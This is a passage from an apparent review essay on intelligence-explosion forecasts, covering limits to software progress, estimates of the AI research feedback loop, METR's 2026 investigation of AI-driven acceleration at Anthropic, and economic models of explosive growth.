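| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the physical constraints on brains | 3 to 100 times |
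| Combining the best of the variation among people | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Coordinating by faster means than language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000 and the high ones about 90 trillion, a range of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden think the top of that range is extremely high and that some of the gains may overlap, so they lower the top to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

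The largest item is also one of the shakiest. It relies on a rule from language models that training should use about 20 pieces of data per adjustable parameter. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting each second as one piece. By this rule, the brain gets far too little data. But a second of sight and sound may contain much more than one piece of data, and Davidson and Houlden grant that the rule may not apply to brains at all. They also note that the gains would far exceed any on record. The largest recorded gain they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model to match GPT-2.

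### From the first speed-up to the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden hold computing power fixed and simulate software progress one doubling at a time. The simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that each think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but progress speeds up much less, because experiments still need computing power and researchers working in parallel duplicate effort.

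Davidson and Houlden gathered several estimates of the initial speed-up in software progress. Five AI researchers' survey answers implied a factor of 10 when they were asked about the total and 28 when they were asked about separate sources of improvement. Interviews for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, implied 21. A simple economic model gives 15, by multiplying a factor of 2.8 from having more researchers by 5.5 from their speed. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

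They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting gains in capability as well as efficiency. At the median speed-up, the next doubling takes 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(0.3(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where r is the returns to research. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2, which they got by adjusting the estimate for computer vision. The 0.3, which they vary between 0.15 and 0.6, means that doubling research labour speeds up progress by only about 23 per cent.

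The model represents the ceiling through r, which falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. Acceleration ends when r drops below 1. If r starts at 1.2, that happens after only a sixth of the distance to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude.

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power, so a year of overall progress corresponds to two years of software progress, or eight doublings. Their median distance to the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude, which they treat as 11 years of overall progress, or 88 doublings. In the median case, the pace of software progress starts at 8 times the recent rate, peaks at about 10.5 times between the fourth and fifth months, and drops back below 8 times in the ninth. By the end of the first year, software has doubled about 35 times, which corresponds to a little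 over four years of overall AI progress. A constant pace of 8 times the recent rate would have produced 32 doublings, so almost all of the gain comes from the initial speed-up rather than the later acceleration.

More dramatic results come from the upper parts of the ranges. Davidson and Houlden drew values at random from all of them and recorded how much overall AI progress, at recent rates, took place in a short period:

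| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The simulation's results come with advice to take at most one significant figure seriously. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. Compressing 30 years of progress into one would require either a ceiling about 30 orders of magnitude away or a new paradigm that the model leaves out.

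These percentages also depend on assumptions that Davidson and Houlden did not vary. They assume that nobody pauses the research to check that it is safe or legal, and that capabilities keep improving with efficiency as they have in recent years. They also set the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power to 1, so a shortage of experiments slows progress but never caps it. These assumptions favour faster progress, but the assumption that companies stop buying chips slows it, since real companies would probably keep buying them. The results barely change if developers have to use part of each gain to retrain faster.

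### Better chips and more of them

The ceiling on software improvement would move if the hardware changed. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore distinguishes three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves software; in the second, it designs better chips; and in the third, AI and robots build more chips. The table gives the room for improvement in orders of magnitude of effective computing power, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

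| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models: months | about 50% | about 12 |
| Chip technology | Updating factories and producing a new stock of chips: many months | about 65% | about 6 |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | about 80% | about 5, or 14 with all the Sun's energy |

The chance of acceleration rises to about 75 per cent with the first two loops together and about 90 per cent with all three. The production loop is the most likely to accelerate because robots that can build everything they need, including more robots, double their output when their number doubles. These probabilities leave out regulation and conflict.

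*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, gives the calculations. Its software estimate again starts from human learning. The current chip paradigm allows about a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency. Beyond that is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit. At about ten erasures per operation, this limit allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with roughly 10^13 today, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.

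The production figure is based on how much energy is available. AI chips use between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these two increases would allow a 300,000-fold expansion. Capturing all the Sun's energy in space would multiply that by about a billion.

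The estimates for the three loops add up to about 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, but the later ones would come much more slowly. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software progress accelerates, stalls after about three orders of magnitude, and resumes only as better chips and new factories arrive. More hardware would also allow algorithms suited to it, so the software loop could start again. In this scenario, significantly superhuman AI comes only after long delays and a large industrial expansion.

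### How much the ceiling matters

A ceiling on software improvement is a good argument against infinite growth but a weak one against bounded acceleration, though sceptics sometimes argue that it makes an intelligence explosion impossible. If the ceiling is 12 orders of magnitude above the current level, software could improve a billionfold and still be at a thousandth of the limit. On a logistic curve, the growth rate at that point would be only 0.1 per cent below the exponential rate.

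A distant ceiling doesn't guarantee a long acceleration, because the acceleration lasts only while r stays above 1. Davidson and Houlden concede that r may not decline as steadily as they assume. Returns might fall much sooner, for instance if further gains needed enormous experiments, or hold up until software was within one order of magnitude of the limit. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom they cite as critics, doubt that an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Tadepalli points out that a government could also limit the acceleration by keeping efficiency gains too slow to sustain it.

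A better objection to the quantified forecasts is that they depend on a guess about where the ceiling is. The next table shows how the results of Davidson and Houlden's equations vary with the ceiling and returns when the other inputs are held at their medians. Each entry is the number of years' worth of overall AI progress made in the first year.

| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | r starts at 1.2 | r starts at 2.4 |
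|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 11 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 16 | 5.1 | 15 |

When r is 1.2, moving the ceiling by a factor of ten billion changes the estimate of progress made in one year by less than two years' worth, because progress slows long before software reaches the ceiling. When r is 2.4, software gets most of the way to the ceiling within the year, so the estimate is close to the assumed distance to the ceiling. The chance of at least 3 years' progress in one year is therefore fairly robust to the assumed ceiling, but the chance of at least 10 years' progress is sensitive to it. In 40 per cent of the simulations, the ceiling is less than 10 years' progress away, so that much progress is impossible.

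The guess about the distance to the limit also affects r. Davidson and Houlden first estimated r at 1.7, then subtracted 0.5 for the progress they expected by 2030, assuming that r falls evenly over the 10 orders of magnitude to the limit. If the limit were 6 orders of magnitude away, the same calculation would reduce r to 0.85, and progress would never accelerate. At 16 orders of magnitude, r would be about 1.4. In a variant that starts earlier, before AI has automated all the research, they moved the limit three orders of magnitude further away and used a median r of 1.7. The chance of at least 10 years' progress in one year rose to 32 per cent in that variant.

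The fastest runs also hit a speed limit before they reach the ceiling. With r at 2.4 and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, software doubles about every five hours at the peak. Davidson and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at one doubling of effective computing power about every day, which is a hundred times the recent pace. If delays in training and testing made every software doubling take at least a week, a year could fit only 52 doublings, or 6.5 years of overall progress, no matter how far away the ceiling is.

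## How strong the feedback loop is now

Most of the models so far begin when AI can do all or nearly all of AI research. AI already does part of that work, so economists have tried to calculate how strong the feedback loop is today. Their results rely heavily on figures that AI companies publish about themselves. In November 2026, METR added an outside investigation of one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

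### The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop by multiplying three elasticities:

loop strength = returns to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency

The product is the further gain in capability that a gain of one unit eventually produces. Self-sustaining acceleration requires it to exceed 1.

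Cunningham and colleagues calculate the first term, r, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. They use an estimate that pretraining efficiency triples every year. Research staff at the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have also each grown about threefold a year, so r is about 1.

They set the third term at 6.5, based on the earlier regression of ECI scores on training computation, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the ECI score by about 0.065 points. The regression measures the effect of more computation, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. That assumption is doubtful if algorithmic gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

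Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they calculated how large it would have to be. With the other terms at 1 and 6.5, the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

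To compare this threshold with experience, they looked at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its programming agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. The calculation is rough, partly because the fourfold figure refers to Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

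Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably wasn't sustaining itself over this period but seems to be getting stronger. In a separate note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How easily the verdict changes

The 9 per cent estimate is so close to the threshold that a different figure for efficiency growth could reverse the conclusion, and the paper cites several. The thresholds below are calculated from its equation, with research effort still tripling every year.

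| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Gain in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining (used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | The whole process of building a model | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | The whole process of building a model | 2.1 | 7% |

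At tenfold growth a year, the estimate of 9 per cent is above the threshold, so the loop sustains itself. The break-even point is about sevenfold.

There is a good case for using the estimates that cover the whole process, because the ECI scores finished models, which benefit from everything developers do after pretraining as well as from pretraining. But the two estimates of this kind, 3.5-fold and 10-fold, are on opposite sides of the break-even point, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the computing figures for models since 2024 as uncertain.

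Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they think such computing is still a small part of research spending, and because their efficiency estimate dates from 2024. If effort were growing fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, the threshold would be about 11 per cent, and the loop would again fall short of it.

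### What reported uplift says about research effort

The other weak point is the fourfold uplift, which Cunningham and colleagues think very likely overstates the gain. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent said AI tools had tripled their speed but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. People may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which are usually worth less than their main work. If the true uplift at Anthropic were twofold, the gain over 16 points would be about 4 per cent per point.

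In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the company's use of a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, its wording and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity.

Even an accurate figure for uplift would overstate the gain in total research effort, because research also requires computing power for experiments. Suppose salaries are a third of research costs and the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 1. Making every researcher four times as productive then multiplies research effort by only 1.6, or about 3 per cent per ECI point. At that rate, the loop has less than a fifth of the strength it needs in the original calibration, and it is still too weak even if efficiency grows tenfold a year.

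Other evidence suggests that AI raises productivity substantially. Favaro and Clark reported that the number of lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa argued in a note for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies a more than twofold uplift from programming agents alone. Favaro and Clark also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while Claude models released in 2025 did so 50 per cent of the time.

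An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If uplift rose from two to four over the last four points, for example, each point would have added about 17 per cent, which is above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

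They also propose a method that does not rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. Older estimates of how developers can trade training costs for running costs imply that one ECI point is worth as much as having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the effect on total research effort. Even at 30 per cent, the share would have to be at least half to reach the 15 per cent threshold. No company has published its share. If it is still small, as Cunningham and colleagues suspect, the loop is well below the threshold. However, the 15 and 30 per cent figures are out of date and combine two studies that used different tasks.

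### Tadepalli's estimate

In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the efficiency of AI labour and the cap that human-only tasks place on research.

Tadepalli estimates both returns by dividing growth rates:

- **Efficiency returns** are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Efficiency here is the useful work a unit of computing power does when a finished model runs, and Tadepalli's central estimate is that it grows 2.5-fold a year. Research labour grows about 2.4-fold, so the returns are 1.07.
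- **Capability returns** are the growth rate of the cap divided by the growth rate of research labour. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. Each doubling of research effort then leaves about two fifths as much work that only humans can do and raises the cap about 11-fold, which is 3.45 doublings.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing every input at random from a range of plausible values. The efficiency condition held in 56 per cent of the simulations and the capability condition in 85 per cent. Both held in the 49 per cent mentioned earlier. Only efficiency was too slow in 37 per cent, only capability in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent.

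The result depends mostly on the growth rate of efficiency. Learning its true value would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli combined four estimates of this growth rate, which differ by a factor of more than ten. Three are based on the prices of running open models, on language-model pretraining and on computer vision, and each alone would give efficiency returns between 1.07 and 1.36. The fourth counts only the algorithmic gains that do not depend on scale and would give returns of about 0.1. It deserves more weight than an outlier usually would, because a loop with fixed hardware can't benefit from ever larger training runs. But it measures the compute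 needed for training, while the relevant quantity in the model is the compute needed to run AI researchers.

Tadepalli's 49 per cent and the loop strength of 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues measure different things. Tadepalli's conditions describe what eventually happens if recent trends continue while AI takes over a growing share of the research. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives the loop's strength while people still do much of the work. A loop can therefore be too weak to sustain itself today and still meet both of Tadepalli's conditions.

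In Tadepalli's equations, AI technology also goes to infinity in finite time when both conditions are met. This happens partly because the equations leave out the generation time. They also leave out AI systems with better research judgement than any human, and such systems could make progress faster than the equations predict.

### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very quickly and to become superhuman in areas where computers can check the answers, such as formal mathematics. He also expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough.

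Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI's records of how its models perform on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human intervention 86 per cent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they could complete tasks of only about 15 minutes with 80 per cent success, and July was no better than the period as a whole. By contrast, METR found that Mythos Preview could complete programming tasks of about three hours at the same success rate. Extrapolating from ECI scores gives about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the length found in OpenAI's research records.

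Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, but the size of the gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as a measure of research ability. AI also still depends on people. According to Naam, Anthropic's figures show that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of the company's research and development tasks but completes none autonomously.

These figures are weaker evidence of how strong the loop is, because AI can speed up research without working alone. If a model does three hours of programming and a researcher spends ten minutes correcting it, OpenAI would count a human intervention, but the researcher would still have avoided most of the work. The success rate could also stay flat despite progress if staff give better models harder tasks of the same length.

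However, a gap as large as Naam's is plausible. In the earlier example, a fourfold uplift in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold. With the threefold growth rates used by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop would then have to become about five times stronger. If the true uplift is twofold, the same adjustment for computing power makes the gap about tenfold.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Using an economic model, they also estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and conclude that this makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

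Their finding counts against the strongest claims, but growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as the Jones model shows. The resources needed per ECI point also rise partly because of how the ECI works. Each extra point requires the same proportional increase in computation and efficiency combined, so it tends to take more resources than the last even during steady exponential growth.

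Smith also reports the opposite case, made by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved suddenly once developers could check answers and let models practise thousands of times. Current AI systems work about ten times as fast as people and don't stop for nights or weekends, so he estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one.

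If salaries are a third of research costs and the elasticity of substitution is 1, 50 times as much labour would raise research effort only about 3.7-fold. This would be a large one-off speed-up, but further acceleration would still depend on the strength of the feedback loop. Patel's comparison with mathematics is more relevant to the middle term in the calibration, because it suggests why AI's contribution to research might rise abruptly. The comparison is strongest for work such as making code run faster, and weaker for choosing a new model design, where checking an idea may require an expensive training run.

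### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Naam also argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. On 5 November 2026, METR published evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic. Its researchers had worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They had interviewed staff and had access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR allows for more uncertainty in its overall judgement. It estimates a speed-up of around twofold on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3, in October 2026 compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

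METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, in a passage Smith quotes, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helped them with research and rarely contributed entirely by itself, though there were signs that this would soon change.

If training computation kept growing at the same rate, software progress must have sped up by more than capability as a whole. Suppose training computation grows 4.5-fold a year, in the middle of the range Cunningham and colleagues report for leading models, and efficiency originally grew between 3-fold and 10-fold a year. Software progress would then have to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capability to improve 1.9 times as fast. These figures are industry-wide, so the result for Anthropic could differ.

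Anthropic's published estimates are somewhat lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, gives figures from two of the company's system cards, which describe its tests of new models. The speed-up was 1.5 or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Based on the public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos brought a single jump and the underlying pace did not change.

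The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, but a doubling matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already passed the point the policy calls "dramatic acceleration". METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company's own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

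The evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the material METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a guide to faster progress. METR acknowledged that AECI could exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

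In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The gap between the twelvefold personal gain and the twofold company-wide gain supports this caution and suggests that the fourfold uplift in the calibration should also be reduced substantially.

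METR found no evidence of a major shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

### Whether the findings conflict

A company can make progress twice as fast because of AI even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period, and feedback multiplies the effect of such outside inputs. If the loop strength is s, a gain of one unit from outside inputs eventually produces a further gain of s, which produces another of s², and so on. For s below 1, the total is 1 + s + s² + …, or 1/(1 − s). If outside inputs grow steadily and s stays constant, the pace of capability growth is eventually this many times what it would be without feedback:

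| Loop strength | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2.3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

On this arithmetic, METR's measurement fits the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues well. A loop with little more than half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration could double the pace of progress once, but progress would slow if the outside inputs then stopped growing.

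The measurement is harder to reconcile with Naam's estimate. If his factor of 5 to 10 refers to the same product of elasticities, the loop strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback eventually makes progress at most 25 per cent faster. In METR's central figures, the speed-up due to AI is about 72 per cent, which implies a loop strength of about 0.4. At the bottom of METR's range, assuming the same 80 per cent share, the speed-up due to AI is 24 per cent, which is just within Naam's estimate.

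Some of the difference may come from timing. The formula describes the pace after the loop has settled, so a measurement taken while feedback is still building up may understate the loop's strength. METR also compared Anthropic's recent pace with a period when AI was already giving some help, which has the same effect. On the other hand, a company that suddenly starts using AI much more gets a burst of progress that may fade as the easiest improvements run out. The 100-fold growth in AI use for programming at OpenAI shows that use can change very abruptly.

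Garicano and Imas's finding is also compatible with METR's, since progress can become faster and more expensive at the same time. Tadepalli's result is compatible with both, because it concerns a later stage in which AI does much more of the research.

A doubling of the pace could also be an early stage of self-sustaining acceleration, because a loop stronger than 1 would pass through the same speed. Later measurements could help distinguish these cases. If the loop strength is steady at about 0.5, Anthropic's pace should settle near twice its old level. If the pace reached four times its old level and stayed there, without faster growth in staff or computing power, the loop strength would have to be about 0.75. A pace that kept rising would be evidence that the loop strength had passed 1, or that AI's contribution to research was still growing.

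## From better AI to faster economic growth

METR's evidence of a faster pace at Anthropic is about AI models, and economic output may not speed up with them. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30 per cent a year in gross world product, the output of the whole world. At that rate, output would double in about two years and eight months, compared with more than 20 years at recent rates. Other economists call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising, or when output in a model becomes infinite on some date, so two models that predict an explosion can describe very different futures.

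### The historical case for accelerating growth

Growth has sped up enormously over thousands of years. The economist Michael Kremer explained this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) with two assumptions. The first is that more people have more ideas, so the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The second is that better technology feeds more people, so population rises until incomes fall back to subsistence. Together they imply dP/dt = kP², where P is population, which is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2.

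The equation fits the data surprisingly well up to the 1960s. World population grew by roughly 0.5 per cent a year in the early nineteenth century, when it was about 1 billion, and by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, when it passed 3 billion. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which together had the most people, also had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania.

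In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman added random shocks to a similar equation and fitted it to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BC. The fitted model's median date for output becoming infinite was 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over the long run instead of settling into steady growth. He didn't expect output to actually become infinite.

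Robin Hanson described the same history as a series of growth modes in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In his account, output doubled about every 225,000 years while people lived by hunting, about every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years or less after the Industrial Revolution. Each mode was very roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that a fourth mode could appear within a century and double output in a matter of days. His account supports a one-off jump in the growth rate, of a kind that has happened twice before, with ordinary exponential growth between jumps.

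The early data are too poor to show whether economic growth followed a hyperbola or a series of steps. Historians have only rough guesses of ancient populations, and estimates of ancient output often multiply those guesses by an assumed income close to subsistence. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the case for a smooth hyperbola therefore depends heavily on unreliable numbers. The reliable data cover only the last few centuries, and one event, the Industrial Revolution, dominates them.

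The pattern also ended. In a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population with a hyperbola that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. Their formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. Population growth peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent a year, whereas Kremer's proportionality would now imply more than 5 per cent.

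Davidson attributes the change from accelerating to steady growth to the demographic transition, in which people have fewer children as they get richer. Before it, extra output led to more people, and so to more ideas. Afterwards, output no longer increased the number of people, and income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. This explanation makes the historical record somewhat relevant to AI, because if AI systems can do people's work, money can buy more workers in the form of chips and electricity, and the feedback between output and ideas could start again. But history only shows acceleration that stopped when one input no longer responded to growth, which is the bounded version of the claim.

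### What full automation would do

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions for explosive growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their simplest case, machines do every task in producing goods. Output is then Y = BK, where K is the stock of capital, including the machines, and B is the yearly output per unit of capital. The size of the human workforce doesn't limit production, so investment can expand it indefinitely.

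Suppose each unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year, people invest a fifth of output, and 5 per cent of the capital wears out every year. Capital then grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. If human researchers also improve B by 3 per cent a year, output grows by 6 per cent a year. After 23 years, B has doubled and output is growing by 14 per cent a year. After another 23 years, output is growing by 30 per cent a year. The growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date, so automating all goods production supports super-exponential growth without a singularity.

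If machines also do all the research, growth becomes singular. In the simplest version, the equations are

dK/dt = sBK

dB/dt = cKB^(1−β)

where s is the share of output that people invest, c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (Wear and tear drops out here for simplicity.) Dividing one equation by the other gives dK/dB = (s/c)B^β, so K eventually rises in proportion to B^(β+1). Putting this back into the second equation makes dB/dt proportional to B².

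The result doesn't depend on β. Even with a β of about 3, roughly what Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy, machines accumulate fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research. In a software loop with fixed hardware, by contrast, β has to be smaller than λ. Diminishing returns are therefore a weak objection to explosive growth when machines can do everything, including building more machines. The important assumptions are that machines can do everything and that land, energy and materials don't run short.

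### How one slow task holds growth down

Suppose building a house consists of planning and construction, which each account for half the cost at first. AI improves planning by 30 per cent a year, while construction improves by only 1 per cent. The elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, is 0.5, so better plans can make up for only some of the construction work. In the table, "output" is the number of houses built relative to the start.

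| Years elapsed | Planning capacity | Output | Growth over the next year | Planning's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 14% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 6.2% | 22% |
| 10 | 14 | 2.0 | 2.7% | 7% |
| 20 | 190 | 2.4 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 2.7 | 1.0% | 0.05% |

AI progress never slows down in this example, but growth falls to the rate of improvement in construction. As plans become cheap, builders spend almost all their money on construction, so further improvements in planning save them very little. Economists call this the Baumol cost disease.

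If an intelligence explosion made planning capacity infinite after ten years, output would rise by only 8 per cent at that moment, because planning would by then account for just 7 per cent of spending. The result would be very different if the same explosion also produced capable construction robots, so the example is an argument against rapid growth only as long as construction remains a human task.

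### Weak links in Jones's work

Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that economic growth will accelerate substantially only after machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links," his term for tasks like construction. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The journal version, *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), points out that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, without making that user 100 million times more productive.

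Jones accepts that AI may be the most transformative technology of the modern era and could eventually raise growth well above the 2 per cent a year the United States has averaged for 150 years. He differs mainly on timing from people who expect an economic explosion soon. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from his essay. Jones also warns that weak links may bring the dangers of AI sooner than the benefits, since an attacker needs to break only one to do great harm.

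Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft they call preliminary. They first ask what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive overnight and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of all spending, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
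|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | one third | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. These results are useful for judging an AI that is brilliant at a few things, but they exclude the next step that proponents of an explosion expect, in which AI with unlimited cognitive ability finds ways to automate the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti present them as a warm-up for a model in which the set of automated tasks grows.

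### Jones and Tonetti's model of past and future automation

The model divides production into many tasks. Firms give a task to a machine when that becomes cheaper than paying a person. Machines improve faster than people, so they take over more tasks over time. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, which become the weak links.

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took them over. In US private business, machines did about 33 per cent of the tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. But capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 per cent, because the automated tasks became cheap.

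The estimates imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at the same kind of work. If machines had improved just as much but had been confined to the tasks they did in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its subsequent growth in total factor productivity. This is historical support for the weak-links argument, because most of the benefit came from using machines for new tasks.

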